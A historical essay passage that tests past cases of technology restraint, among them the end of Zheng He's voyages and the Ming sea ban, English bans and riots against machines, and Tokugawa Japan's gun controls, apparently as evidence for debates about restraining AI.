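Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to an eight-year-old. The officials who now governed cancelled all further voyages, abolished the post of commandant of sea-going ships and dismissed the troops under it. They also stopped most of the state's production of silk, porcelain and ironware, and sent visiting foreign envoys home by way of Malacca.

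The sequence fits Siu's explanation, because voyages generally resumed under emperors who controlled the court and stopped under those who depended on officials. But it would look much the same if the officials had thought the voyages wasteful or had disapproved of overseas adventures on principle. Their other actions in 1435 and 1436 are better evidence, because objections to the voyages would not explain them. The officials audited every eunuch's office in the palace, took the storehouses away from the eunuchs and gave the emperor a fixed allowance, drawn from 15 per cent of the empire's tax grain.

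The Mongol frontier is the other common explanation for the end of the voyages. It doesn't explain the halt in 1435 well, because the great defeat came fourteen years later, in 1449, when the Mongols captured the emperor. By then he was an adult and had been reviving overseas contacts, with missions to Champa (now southern Vietnam) and Sumatra. The defeat ended that revival, so the frontier helps to explain why the great voyages never resumed. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), a student journal article, more broadly attributes the neglect of the coast to a land-based outlook and fear of the northern steppe. But a permanent outlook of that kind can't explain why the same dynasty first sent out seven fleets.

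The historian Timothy Brook, as summarised by Zurndorfer, thinks the voyages had achieved their purpose, which was to bring foreign rulers into the tribute system. In this system, envoys presented gifts to the emperor and received gifts and trading rights in return. Once envoys were coming regularly, China no longer needed to send great fleets to fetch them. This is compatible with Siu's account. If Brook is right, the officials also gave up less than the size of the fleets suggests.

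### How much China lost

*Empire in the Western Ocean* (Lo 2024), a history of the early Ming navy published after its author's death, ends in 1449. Elleman writes in his *Editor's Preface* that in 1405 the court ordered shipyards to build more than 1,000 ocean-going ships, including 48 "treasure ships", the largest class. The yards may not have completed them all. In his own preface, Lo describes a navy that dominated maritime Asia from 1405 to 1435 and declined after the Mongol victory, when the court moved military resources from sea to land.

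Ming sea power clearly declined, but it is uncertain by how much. Siu found orders to break up sea-going ships or convert them into "fast boats" that could not sail on the deep sea, but the *Veritable Records* mention this only for Zhejiang. They describe ships being dismantled and converted, not burned en masse as in the popular story. Officials also moved grain shipments from the sea to the canal and sent marines to work on river transport, but most of the coastal guard stayed at its posts.

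China kept building sea-going ships. The court had one made for envoys from Bengal in 1439 and another for envoys from Java in 1447. In 1446 the emperor planned to punish a senior official because a ship for the Ryukyu Islands was late. Andrew Wilson, cited by Zurndorfer, argues that historians have exaggerated the later neglect of the navy, since the state kept large numbers of vessels for coastal defence. Li Zhaoxiang, a sixteenth-century director of the imperial shipyards at Nanjing, recorded the dimensions of the large vessels built there. Knowledge of the routes also survived. A Chinese sailing manual that reached Oxford in 1639 gives compass bearings as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf.

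China certainly lost the organisation that could send tens of thousands of men across the Indian Ocean. It may also have lost the ability to build uniquely large ships, but that depends on how large the treasure ships were. Popular accounts such as San José State University's *The Chinese Treasure Fleets* describe the biggest as 400 feet long with nine masts. Dimensions on this scale come from the official history of the Ming, compiled under the next dynasty, and recent researchers have challenged them. If the ships were much shorter, China lost less shipbuilding ability, because its later ships were closer to them in size.

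*Fir and Empire*, a history of China's forests, points out that fleets on this scale also depended on timber, since the yards could build the ships an emperor ordered only if they had the wood. It also calls the usual comparison with Europe's age of discovery "positively misleading", because China and Europe had such different resources, strategic needs and political limits. Zheng He's ships carried soldiers to impress foreign rulers along trade routes that merchants had used for centuries. It is far from obvious that more such voyages would have reached America.

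### Smugglers, pirates and the opening of Yuegang

Smuggling gangs first appear in court records in the 1430s, just as the voyages were ending. Siu concludes that private traders were filling the gap left by the state fleets, often under cover of fishing. The historian Lin Renchuan had argued instead that the strictness of the ban drove trade into private hands. The timing fits Siu's explanation better, because the ban was already some sixty years old by then. But the records include only smugglers whom officials caught, so part of the increase could be due to officials searching harder.

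Many local officials weren't searching for smugglers. Most of the smuggling cases that Siu found for 1368 to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean shipwrecked on the coast in 1488, described merchants who regularly travelled overseas and openly sold foreign goods. The central government worried more about disorder. Piracy had grown along with the smuggling, and in 1449 the pirate leader Huang Xiaoyang began a months-long siege of Guangzhou. The court responded by repeating the ban, but coastal officials kept tolerating the trade.

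By the sixteenth century, private sea trade was very profitable. Lin reports in *Fukien's Private Sea Trade in the 16th and 17th Centuries* that silk sold in Japan for about ten times its price in China. One wave of piracy struck the coast from 1504 to 1524, and a worse one began in 1548. The Chinese called these raiders *wokou*, "Japanese pirates", but Zurndorfer notes that they included Siamese, Malaccans, Portuguese and many Chinese. Several of the most powerful leaders had once been legitimate Chinese merchants. The historian Robert Antony argues that the ban encouraged the crime it was meant to prevent, by making criminals of much of the coastal population. The ban on fishing boats in 1551 probably made this worse.

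The best-known smuggling port was Yuegang, or Moon Harbour, in Fujian province. Lin describes a sheltered stretch of water with many small inlets, hundreds of miles from the office that was supposed to enforce the ban. In 1567, the year a new emperor took the throne, Fujian's governor, Tu Zemin, proposed legalising the trade, and the court agreed. Yuegang became a licensed port that issued some 110 sailing permits a year. Lin multiplies these by 300 people a ship to estimate that 33,000 sailed from there to the Philippines each year. That is probably much too high for legal traffic, since Zurndorfer reports only sixteen permits a year for Manila, though many more ships went there than the rules allowed. Trade with Japan remained illegal, so merchants took out licences for other places and sailed to Japan anyway.

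### Could one decision end a technology?

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond uses the end of the voyages to explain why Europe overtook China. He regards the struggle between the eunuchs and their opponents as ordinary politics that could happen anywhere, and compares it to the laws that held back public electric lighting in London in the 1880s. The difference, he argues, was that one government ruled all of China. A single decision therefore stopped the fleets everywhere, and it became irreversible because no shipyards remained to build ships that could have proved it a mistake. In divided Europe, an explorer turned down by one backer could try another. Diamond says that Columbus failed with five backers before the king and queen of Spain agreed to pay. From such comparisons he derives his "optimal fragmentation principle", that a moderate degree of division is best for innovation.

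He is right about the factions, but the court made more than one decision about the voyages, stopping them three times and restarting them twice within fifteen years. China's unity made both easy, since a determined emperor needed nobody else's permission.

The decision was also not irreversible in the way Diamond describes, because the shipyards kept working. Siu recounts that when the Chenghua emperor (reigned 1465–1487) showed an interest in new expeditions, some officials ordered the destruction of the government's archive on Zheng He. They evidently thought the voyages could resume, since otherwise they would have had little reason to destroy the records.

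The argument fails completely for private shipping. The same unified government banned private voyages for almost two centuries, and for most of that time its coastal officials helped people break the ban. The coastal provinces had their own interests, and a smuggler who met a strict magistrate could move to another harbour, much as Columbus moved to another court.

The Ming case does support the narrower claim that political unity made it possible to end a programme with a single sponsor. Only the Chinese state could pay for Zheng He's armadas, and no merchant had any reason to copy them. When the court lost interest, an admiral had no second Chinese government to take the plan to. But unity did not give the state the power to suppress a technology that thousands of people could use at a profit.

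### Two restraints, two verdicts

The end of the state voyages passes the existence test, because dated orders record it, and the behaviour test, because the Ming court never sent out another large fleet. The temptation to send more fleets was real but limited. Several emperors wanted the revenue and prestige, but the officials who made the decision stood to gain from ending the voyages, and no rival navy threatened China in 1435. The restraint also does well on duration, since it held for two centuries, until the dynasty fell, even though at least two emperors wanted to undo it.

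The sea ban was also real, and the temptation to break it was far stronger. It seems to have held fairly well until the 1430s. After that, it made private trade more dangerous and violent but did not stop it. The ban was formally in force for 196 years, but it clearly changed behaviour for perhaps sixty of them. Smugglers, pirates and sympathetic officials at home did more to end it than any outside rival, although the Portuguese had been in the region since the 1510s.

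Neither the end of Zheng He's voyages nor the ban on private sea trade holds up as the cause of China's falling behind Europe, which is the result that the warnings about AI depend on. According to Zurndorfer, historians no longer treat this period as a missed opportunity. Chinese merchants traded across Southeast Asia throughout the ban, and by one estimate about half of the world's recorded silver production between 1500 and 1800 ended up in China. The Ming government did little to support its merchants abroad, even after 1567, and that may have harmed the country. But this was a long-standing policy towards trade, and neither restraint is enough to explain it.

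## English rules and riots against labour-saving machines, 1551 to the 1830s

England's ban on gig mills was law for about 257 years, longer than the Ming sea ban, but many clothiers ignored it. A gig mill is a rotating drum set with teasels (prickly plant heads) that raises the nap on woollen cloth so that workers can shear it smooth. Without one, shearmen raised the nap by hand.

Parliament passed the Act in its 1551 to 1552 session, under Edward VI. It prohibited mills for "perching and burling" (inspecting cloth and picking out knots) because, according to the preamble, they were spoiling the cloth. Going by that wording, the Act was about quality at least as much as jobs.

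The Act became important again around 1802, when clothiers brought gig mills into Wiltshire and riots broke out there and in Somerset. Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, quotes an account in which the trouble continued because the workmen learned that an ancient law against the gig mill was still on the statute book. If they had to learn of it, the authorities can hardly have been enforcing it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, adds that clothiers in neighbouring Gloucestershire had used similar machines for some time. Since the Act covered both counties, resistance from Wiltshire's shearmen is a more likely reason that Wiltshire had gone without them.

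The clothiers argued that the Act did not cover their machines, because the machines raised the nap and the Act named only perching and burling. The argument was self-serving but had some basis, since after 250 years it was unclear whether a Tudor gig mill had been the same machine. Parliament never settled the question. Although the shearmen had asked it to enforce the law, it suspended the old woollen laws year by year from 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

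### Elizabeth I and the stocking frame

The best-known English example is a frame for knitting stockings, which nobody banned. In the usual story, a clergyman named William Lee invented it in 1589, and Elizabeth I refused him a patent because it would ruin her poor subjects who lived by knitting. Suleyman cites this story, and Conversable Economist's *The story of William Lee and his knitting machine* (2019) notes that a World Bank report and the bestseller *Why Nations Fail* repeat it too.

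That post, on an economics blog, traces the queen's words to a history of framework knitting that Gravenor Henson published in 1831, 242 years after the supposed event. Henson was a trade-union leader who wanted the government to regulate industry to protect workers' living standards, so the story suited his cause. He heard it from old stocking makers, one of whom had started his apprenticeship in 1711. He gave only the gist of the queen's answer, which he wrote "is said to have been to the following purport".

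Earlier versions of the story don't include the motive. Blackner, in *Framework-Knitting Branch*, a chapter of an 1815 history of Nottingham, wrote that Elizabeth treated Lee "with neglect, if not with contempt". He guessed that she was preoccupied with her victory over the Spanish Armada or with her admirers. The inscription on a portrait of Lee, reproduced in *Andrew Ure on the Early History of the Hosiery Industry*, says only that he was "despised" and went to France.

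The documents from Lee's lifetime don't support the story either. Costume Historian's *Framework Knitting in England to 1700* (2024), which draws on the historian Negley Harte, gives a partnership agreement of June 1600 as the first reference to him. In 1609 the Weavers' Company of London admitted him as a "weaver of silk stockings by engine", and he was supposed to pay it £1 for every machine he set up, so London's weavers were evidently willing to let him use the machine. By 1612 he was in business in Rouen. Modern historians generally reject the story of the queen's refusal.

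Even if Henson was right, the queen did not restrain the technology. She refused Lee money and a monopoly, but he could still use his frame and anyone else could copy it. In Henson's version she also objected to giving one man the exclusive right to make stockings for all her subjects, at a time when Parliament was growing angry about royal monopolies. The early machine also made coarser fabric, reportedly with 8 stitches to the inch, while surviving stockings from the period have 15 to 25.

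Most of Lee's workmen later brought their frames back from France. England had about 700 frames in 1669 and 8,000 or 9,000 by 1714. By the 1690s Parliament was penalising anyone who sent a frame abroad.

### The Act against sawmills that never existed

Maas was right, in the essay for Verfassungsblog, that Parliament's supposed ban on sawmills was a myth. Cooney searched for any such measure between 1660 and 1734 and found none, nor any later repeal that would point to one. Reference books still stated as fact that Parliament had banned sawmills to protect the hand sawyers. The earliest such book Cooney cites is a builder's dictionary of 1734, though Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, quotes much the same passage from another dictionary, dated 1726. The only official restriction Cooney found was a 1635 order by Charles I forbidding the use of one wind-powered mill.

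Maas also claims that the myth kept investors away for centuries, and this has some contemporary support. Robert Dossie, writing in 1768 for the Society of Arts, which gave prizes for useful inventions, thought the mistaken belief was "perhaps, the principal cause" of the lack of mills. But written evidence of the belief goes back only to the 1720s, while sawmills had existed on the Continent since the Middle Ages. The Society also knew by the late 1750s that there was no such Act, and it was well placed to tell investors. Sawmills still did not become common until the 1820s, though correcting the belief should have had a quicker effect if it had been the main obstacle.

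Cost explains more about why England had few sawmills. England bought much of its wood already sawn, a good deal of it from Dutch windmills, which could cut in four or five days what took hand sawyers sixty days. The Dutch had 450 such mills in 1731. Bowett calculates that importing oak boards was cheaper than importing logs and having English sawyers cut them. An English mill could have reduced the cost of cutting, but Cooney argues that England lacked the large forests, and the rivers for floating logs, that made mills profitable elsewhere. The Spey valley in Scotland had both, and it had at least 20 mills by 1735.

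In a second article under the same title, Cooney (1998) accepted an objection to this argument, that coastal mills could have used imported logs. He then gave more weight to Dutch competition. English buyers were still using mechanical sawing, but they were paying the Dutch to do it. He also allowed that where profits were modest, fear of the sawyers could have been enough to deter investors.

There was good reason to fear the sawyers. In December 1767 the timber merchant Charles Dingley completed a wind-powered sawmill at Limehouse, in east London, for £4,454. On 10 May 1768 a crowd of sawyers attacked it. Past Tense's *The reason given for this outrage… is that it deprived many persons* (2016) reports that 500 sawyers burned the mill down. One man's indictment, reprinted by Rosoman (2022), mentions a hundred or more people, and Bowett describes only partial destruction. When Dingley's clerk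 asked the crowd what they wanted, they told him that the mill was working while thousands of them were starving. The jury acquitted the man named in the indictment, but a court sentenced the sawyers' leader to seven years in prison.

Repairs cost £1,231 and took six months. By 1795 the mill had stood idle for many years, but Dingley had died in 1769 and his trading partner's business had failed ten years later. The riot therefore delayed the mill briefly, and commercial trouble more likely closed it.

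### How the state changed sides

Parliament responded to the Limehouse riot by awarding Dingley £2,000 and passing an Act in 1769 that made it a felony to destroy mills and industrial engines. Attacks on James Hargreaves's cotton-spinning machines in the north had also alarmed Parliament. An Act of 1727 had already set the death penalty for destroying machinery used to make woollen cloth or hosiery, according to a Victorian historian of the hosiery trade quoted in History of Information's *William Felkin Reports that Luddism Began with the Destruction of Stocking Frames*.

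Workers still looked to the law for protection. Knitters in the Midlands raised money from 1805 to prosecute a man who practised and taught the trade without having served an apprenticeship. They relied on a royal charter of the 1660s. In February 1809, according to Blackner, the court ruled that the knitters' company could no longer enforce its charter against outsiders. Parliament repealed the gig mill Act four months later. The Luddites began breaking machines in 1811. War and high food prices contributed a lot to this, but both groups of workers had first tried the courts or Parliament and lost.

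Only some of the Luddites were resisting new technology. In Nottinghamshire they were framework knitters, who earned their living on later versions of Lee's machine and broke the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods. Yorkshire's shearmen, known as croppers, attacked labour-saving gig mills and shearing frames. In Lancashire, rioters burned a power-loom mill at Westhoughton in April 1812.

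The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808, as the historian Eric Hobsbawm noted. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, soon reduced the penalty to transportation, and restored the death penalty in 1817. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, considers this change of sides one of the main reasons Britain industrialised first. In *The Technology Trap* (2019) he distinguishes machines that help workers from machines that replace them. He argues that rulers before the eighteenth century often blocked the second kind because unemployed workers might riot or rebel, and the rulers themselves had little to gain. In Britain, merchants and manufacturers then gained influence in Parliament, and competition with other states made falling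 behind more dangerous than unrest at home. Governments therefore protected the machines, and factory owners could install them even where workers fought back.

The second half of this argument is well supported, because the statutes and the troops are on record. The first half is much weaker, at least for England. Frey uses the story of Lee's patent. Without that story and the imaginary sawmill Act, the evidence that English rulers blocked labour-saving machines is mainly a gig mill statute that clothiers ignored and Charles I's order against a single sawmill. If the Crown had rarely stopped such machines, its later support for them was a smaller change than Frey supposes.

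The economic historian Robert Allen offers a rival explanation. He argues that Britain's high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with machines there earlier than elsewhere. The sawmills fit this view quite well. The 1769 Act protected them, but they spread only half a century later, when steam power, a growing supply of unsawn timber and demand from the cities had made them profitable. Cooney notes that textile workers were just as hostile to machinery as the sawyers, but their hostility did little to delay it because the prospective profits were large. Frey's account and Allen's are compatible, since owners needed both a reason to buy machines and confidence that they could keep them. But the English cases give more support to the view that profit decided when a machine spread.

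### Did riots delay the machines?

The Yorkshire Luddites failed to keep out the machines they hated most. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) cites contemporary figures of 5 gig mills in the county in 1806 and 72 in 1817. The croppers may have delayed individual owners, but any general delay ended within a few years of the hangings.

Farm labourers had more success in the Swing riots, named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader in whose name they signed threatening letters. Threshing, or beating grain loose from the husk, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers in the south and east burned farm property, demanded higher wages and attacked threshing machines, 514 of them by the end of the year. Courts passed 252 death sentences, but the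 authorities carried out only nineteen.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines had caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, combined these with machines recorded in official farming surveys, and matched the results to more than 3,000 riots across 9,674 parishes. A riot occurred in 13.6 per cent of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of those with one.

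This comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which did not depend on the labourers' mood. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and in Britain wheat was harder to grow on heavy clay. As a parish's share of heavy soil rises from zero to 100 per cent, the number of recorded machines falls by about half, and riots also become much rarer. Before 1830, unrest had been similar in areas of heavy and light soil. This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots, although wheat parishes may have differed in other ways that mattered in a bad year.

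The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each machine, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably too high because the records miss many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If the records missed machines everywhere at about that rate, the true figure would be nearer 0.7 extra riots per machine.

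Machines were also only one of several grievances, as the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) emphasises. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals.

None of this shows that the riots kept machines out. The main evidence that they did is in the abstract of an earlier working paper. *Rage Against the Machines*, which shares its title with the 2020 article, reported that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed "for decades thereafter" in the affected areas. This finding does not appear in the abstract or conclusions of the 2020 article. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé had similarly judged that threshing machines did not return on the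 old scale and that the labourers' machine-breaking was the most effective of the century.

Surplus labour, rather than fear, could explain a slower return of the machines. In parts of the south, so many men needed work that threshing by hand cost little, and farmers paid local taxes to support the men they put out of work. Caprettini and Voth cite an Oxfordshire farmer, described in a survey of 1850–51, who had so many men to employ that he gave up the plough and had them dig with spades. Such a farmer had little reason to replace a broken threshing machine, whether or not he feared another riot.

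### The five tests

An owner who gives up a working machine because rioting neighbours threaten to burn his barn is still exercising restraint, even though they have no authority to impose it.

| Case | Existence | Behaviour | Temptation | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gig mill Act | Passes | Mostly fails; Gloucestershire used the machines | Strong by 1800 | Shearmen probably did more than the Act | 257 years in law, far less in practice |
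| Lee's stocking frame | Fails; even the story has no ban | Fails | Limited at first by coarse knitting | Fails | None |
| Sawmills | No Act; one royal order in 1635 | Few mills before the 1820s | Weak while imported boards were cheap | Mainly cost, with some fear of riots | No ban to measure |
| Luddite attacks | Unclear how many owners held back | Fails in Yorkshire by 1817 | Strong | Little lasting effect to explain | A few years at most |
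| Swing riots | Probably passes | Probably passes | Modest where labour was cheap | Partly passes | Possibly decades |

The Swing riots are the best English evidence that resistance can hold back a machine already in use. They held back the threshing machine even though the government was hanging and transporting rioters. But many of the farmers who gave up threshing machines lost little by it. Yorkshire's clothiers would have lost much more by going without gig mills, and they installed them as soon as the army had made it safe.

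## Guns in Japan from 1543 to 1867

Japan's rulers restricted guns for about 250 years, but the Japanese never gave them up. Under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from 1603, villagers kept thousands of guns to protect their crops, and samurai studied marksmanship as a martial art. Shooting people did become rare. Noel Perrin popularised the story that Japan gave up guns, and writers on AI still cite it. This most famous example of technology restraint is based on a real change, but its account of that change is mostly inaccurate.

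### What Perrin claimed

Perrin was a professor of English at Dartmouth College, not a historian of Japan. In his account, as Watt summarised it, Portuguese sailors brought the first guns in 1543, a Japanese noble bought them, and an arms industry grew very quickly. By 1575 one side in a battle could field 10,000 gunners, and twenty years later Japan had 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that Japan had probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its hand guns and the skill of its gunners. From 1603, Japan began to give up guns. Samurai had spent their careers mastering the sword, bow and spear, and they hated facing peasants who had quickly learned to shoot. The government took control of gun-making and allowed only a tiny output.

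The first half of this story holds up fairly well. In *Tools and regalia*, a survey of firearms in the Tokugawa period, Galindo García (2026) writes that the army of 1575 probably had fewer guns than in the usual account. But 1,200 of the 2,670 men that the Date family of Sendai deployed in 1600 carried guns.

Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have disputed Perrin's claim that Japan stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637 and became almost free of them. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their case, which comes mainly from Hisashi Fujiki, Kouichi Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto, who found no support for the claim in the archives. Their work had little effect on writers in English. Enomoto found people on both sides of the American gun debate, including a member of the National Rifle Association, still treating Perrin's story as fact.

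Perrin's thesis conflates three claims: that the Japanese stopped owning guns, stopped making them and stopped improving them. The evidence counts against him on ownership, is mixed on manufacture and largely supports him on improvement.

### Who owned guns

Much of the legend goes back to a 1588 order by Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who unified Japan. The first article of this "sword hunt" required villagers to surrender their swords, short swords, bows, spears, firearms and any other weapons. The second article covered only swords and short swords, which was closer to what officials collected. Galindo García cites a list of confiscations from Kaga province with 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Another list, from 1590, has 26 guns and 2,980 swords of both kinds.

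According to Enomoto, the order was mainly about rank. A samurai wore two swords, so stopping villagers from wearing them made it clear who was a warrior. Hideyoshi's government let villagers keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals. It seems to have banned firing them in three areas near his castle, but people there could still own them. Officials may also have collected few guns because nobody had surveyed the countryside to find out who had them.

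Under the Tokugawa, the rules differed from one lord's domain to the next. Hosokawa Tadatoshi, lord of Kumamoto in the south, went so far as to order villagers to carry short swords in 1633, and he penalised those who didn't. He also counted their guns. Enomoto gives his figures and several others:

| Place | Year | Guns held by villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, main districts | 1634 | 1,630 |
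| Kumamoto, main districts | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | Over 1,000 |
| Shiiba mountain villages (955 households in 1745) | 1745 | 436 |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |
| Mibu | 1863 | 158 |

The increase at Kumamoto may partly reflect a more thorough count, but the figures are inconsistent with Japan giving up guns. In Matsumoto, the domain's warriors had only 200 guns, about a fifth as many as the villagers.

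The Matsumoto figure needs qualifying, though, because officials confiscated 500 of the 1,040 guns in what is almost certainly the same survey, according to Galindo García. Villagers used 439 of the rest to scare animals off crops, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, so they kept about 540, which was still more than the warriors had. Larger domains licensed thousands of guns for hunting and guarding crops, with 2,780 in Owari and 6,994 in Kishū. Galindo García also lists 3,080 guns as confiscated in Owari and 8,013 in Kishū, but these look more like survey totals, since they are only 300 and 1,019 higher than the numbers of licensed guns.

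The best evidence against Perrin comes from the years when he says guns were disappearing. In 1637 an estimated 14,000 villagers rose against their lords in Shimabara and Amakusa, in the south-west. Many were good shots because they hunted vermin, which may be one reason a government force of about 120,000 struggled to defeat them. Afterwards the lord of Karatsu, whose domain had been part of the rising, confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords and short swords from the surviving rebels. The shogunate removed him for failing to prevent the revolt. His successor, Yamazaki Ieharu, took office in 1639 and immediately gave the weapons back, even though the government had about as good a reason and opportunity to disarm villagers as it could have had.

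Galindo García repeats an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan during the Tokugawa period. The estimate is based on the number of samurai, not on a count of guns, so the true figure could be far higher. The Portuguese traveller Fernão Mendes Pinto's higher figure of 300,000 for 1556 is hard to believe, because the Portuguese guns had arrived only thirteen years earlier.

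Villagers mostly thought of these guns as farm tools. *Displaying Authority* (Lauro 2012), a thesis on guns in Tokugawa ceremony, takes this point from the historian David Howell, another of Perrin's critics. The village of Sanbagawa, in the mountainous province of Kōzuke, listed 94 guns in 1839, then found six more on a recount.

### How many guns the smiths made

In 1607 the shogunate ordered makers of guns and gunpowder to move to Nagahama, near Kyoto, where the village of Kunitomo was already a centre of the trade. They had to clear their orders with the government in Edo (now Tokyo), and they were not supposed to travel to other provinces or share their methods. A commissioner of guns enforced the rules. The government also paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so they would not need to sell guns illegally to survive.

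This was a serious attempt to control an industry. But Galindo García's description of Nagahama as the only authorised centre can't have stayed true for long, because Sakai, a port near Osaka, was soon making many more guns. Its smiths could make about 290 a year in the 1620s. They made 3,883 in 1653 and around 2,500 a year in the 1660s. War had destroyed Sakai in 1615, according to *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶* (Yabuta 2023), a study of the city's smiths, so the increase was partly a recovery. Even so, Sakai's output peaked half a century after Japan had supposedly begun to give up guns.

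Output then fell sharply, though it is unclear how far. Galindo García says in one paragraph that Sakai made about 500 guns a year from 1688 to 1704, and in the next that it made fewer than fifty. Galindo García cites the same page of a book by the historian Takehisa Udagawa for both figures, so at least one must be a mistake. The higher figure is more plausible, because Sakai still had 67 gunsmiths in 1695 and fewer than fifty guns a year would have been less than one each. By 1715 only about twenty gunsmiths remained.

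The figures for Nagahama are also in doubt. According to Galindo García, its smiths made 53 large guns and 334 small ones between 1625 and 1673, and 34 large and 250 small ones between 1706 and 1714. lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post that draws on Perrin and his defender Alexander Astroth, gives nearly the same numbers but treats them as standing government orders, for large guns one year and small ones the next. The second reading makes more sense. If the numbers were totals, more than forty families of smiths would have made about eight guns a year between them in the first period and over thirty in the second, a fourfold rise during the supposed decline. If they were orders in alternate years, the average fell by roughly a quarter, from about 190 guns a year to about 140, and this covers only what the shogunate bought.

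The steepest falls in production came after new rules on ownership. In 1657 the shogunate limited the use of guns in the Kantō, the region around Edo, and in 1661 it told lords and magistrates there to license hunters and confiscate other people's guns. In the 1680s the shogun Tsunayoshi extended these controls to the whole country, as part of a wider campaign against everyday violence and the killing of animals. He encouraged farmers to scare animals away with blank shots. A later shogun, Yoshimune, relaxed the rules on live ammunition and told villages to request as many guns as they needed to protect their crops.

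By then the old centres had lost part of their market to local gunsmiths. They could not easily compete, because Kunitomo's smiths could not take private orders until 1731, and Sakai's could not until 1746. Some lords also evaded the controls. *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a guide from Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up his own gun works, which ran until the nineteenth century. The figures for Nagahama and Sakai therefore overstate the national decline.

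Hayashi's *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (2024), a computer reconstruction of how smiths made matchlocks, reports that the Inoue family's workshop in Sakai increased its output from the middle of the Tokugawa period, while the city's five oldest gunsmithing houses declined. More than 20,000 of the family's documents survive, and they show new orders still increasing late in the period, according to *鉄炮鍛冶屋敷講演会「堺と国友」を開催します* (2024), Sakai City's notice of a public lecture.

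Low production also doesn't mean that people were giving up their guns. Most guns in circulation dated from before the peace, and a gun that farmers fire at boar can last for generations. Japan was losing no guns in battle, so it needed few new ones.

### Why the design stood still

Perrin's case is stronger on whether Japanese guns improved. The guns of 1543 were matchlocks, which fire when a trigger lowers a burning cord onto the powder. European armies later replaced them with flintlocks, which use a spark from a flint instead. According to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, matchlocks remained the dominant firearm in Japan for more than three centuries. Smiths made small changes, such as lighter barrels and screws in the firing mechanism, but kept the basic design.

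Flintlocks, an alternative to the matchlock, had reached Japan by 1643. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but they remained diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

In a passage quoted by lupusyonderboy, Astroth argues that gun manufacturing and innovation ceased in the seventeenth century because the shogunate "deliberately put an end to" them, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. The shogunate controlled the smiths and foreign trade, so lords could not get guns at home or abroad. Once the lords could not arm themselves, the shogunate had no need to make guns either.

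The historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think peace is a sufficient explanation. Lorge writes that the gunpowder revolution in Japan was "rendered irrelevant by peace". Totman writes that guns were an expensive and cumbersome deterrent once the samurai had stopped fighting each other and the public had no means of resisting them. The village gun counts are hard to reconcile with his claim that the public had no means of resistance, but his point about the samurai does not depend on that claim.

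The timing of the fall in production supports Astroth. Large-scale fighting ended in 1638, yet Sakai made more guns in the 1650s and 1660s than in the 1620s, and production fell steeply only after the new controls. If peace alone had been responsible, production should have fallen sooner. But Astroth goes too far in saying that manufacturing ceased, and Sendai's secret works show that a determined lord could get guns.

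The argument from peace is stronger on improvement. The shogunate had flintlocks and the power to order more, and its restrictions on lords and villagers did not prevent it from re-equipping its own troops, but it evidently saw no need. Astroth's explanation is that the lords posed no threat, which is close to saying that peace had removed the demand. The two accounts differ mainly on where the peace came from. Astroth argues that the gun controls helped to produce it. That is plausible, but the shogunate also held lords' families hostage in Edo, limited their fortifications and made them pay for costly journeys to the capital, so it is hard to say how much the gun controls added.

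Perrin's own explanation, that samurai despised guns, holds up less well. Lauro traces the common claim that the Japanese thought guns were "for cowards alone" to a Jesuit missionary who died in 1570, when the use of guns was still growing. In the Tokugawa period, more than two hundred schools taught gunnery, and marksmanship joined the traditional martial arts. When lords travelled to Edo, gunners often marched near the front of the procession, with their weapons in scarlet covers. Three of the eight men on a popular roster of brave warriors from late in the period were famous for their skill with guns.

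This prestige may have discouraged new designs. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, notes that Western armies relied on massed fire while Japanese gunnery emphasised the skill of the individual marksman. A flintlock loads faster and avoids having burning cords in a crowded rank, but these advantages matter much less to a man shooting at a target.

### The rule against shooting people

In 1610 the shogunate forbade villagers to use bows, spears or guns in disputes over land and water, and threatened to kill everyone in a village that disobeyed. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but avoided armed fights with their neighbours because they feared the government's response. They also had less reason to fight, since they could now take disputes to court and rely on their lord to deal with serious threats.

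Villagers who protested against their lords, for example to get their annual tribute reduced, sometimes brought guns but fired them only as signals. Lords largely refrained from shooting at protesters. Historians have inferred from this that the two sides had an informal agreement not to use guns on each other.

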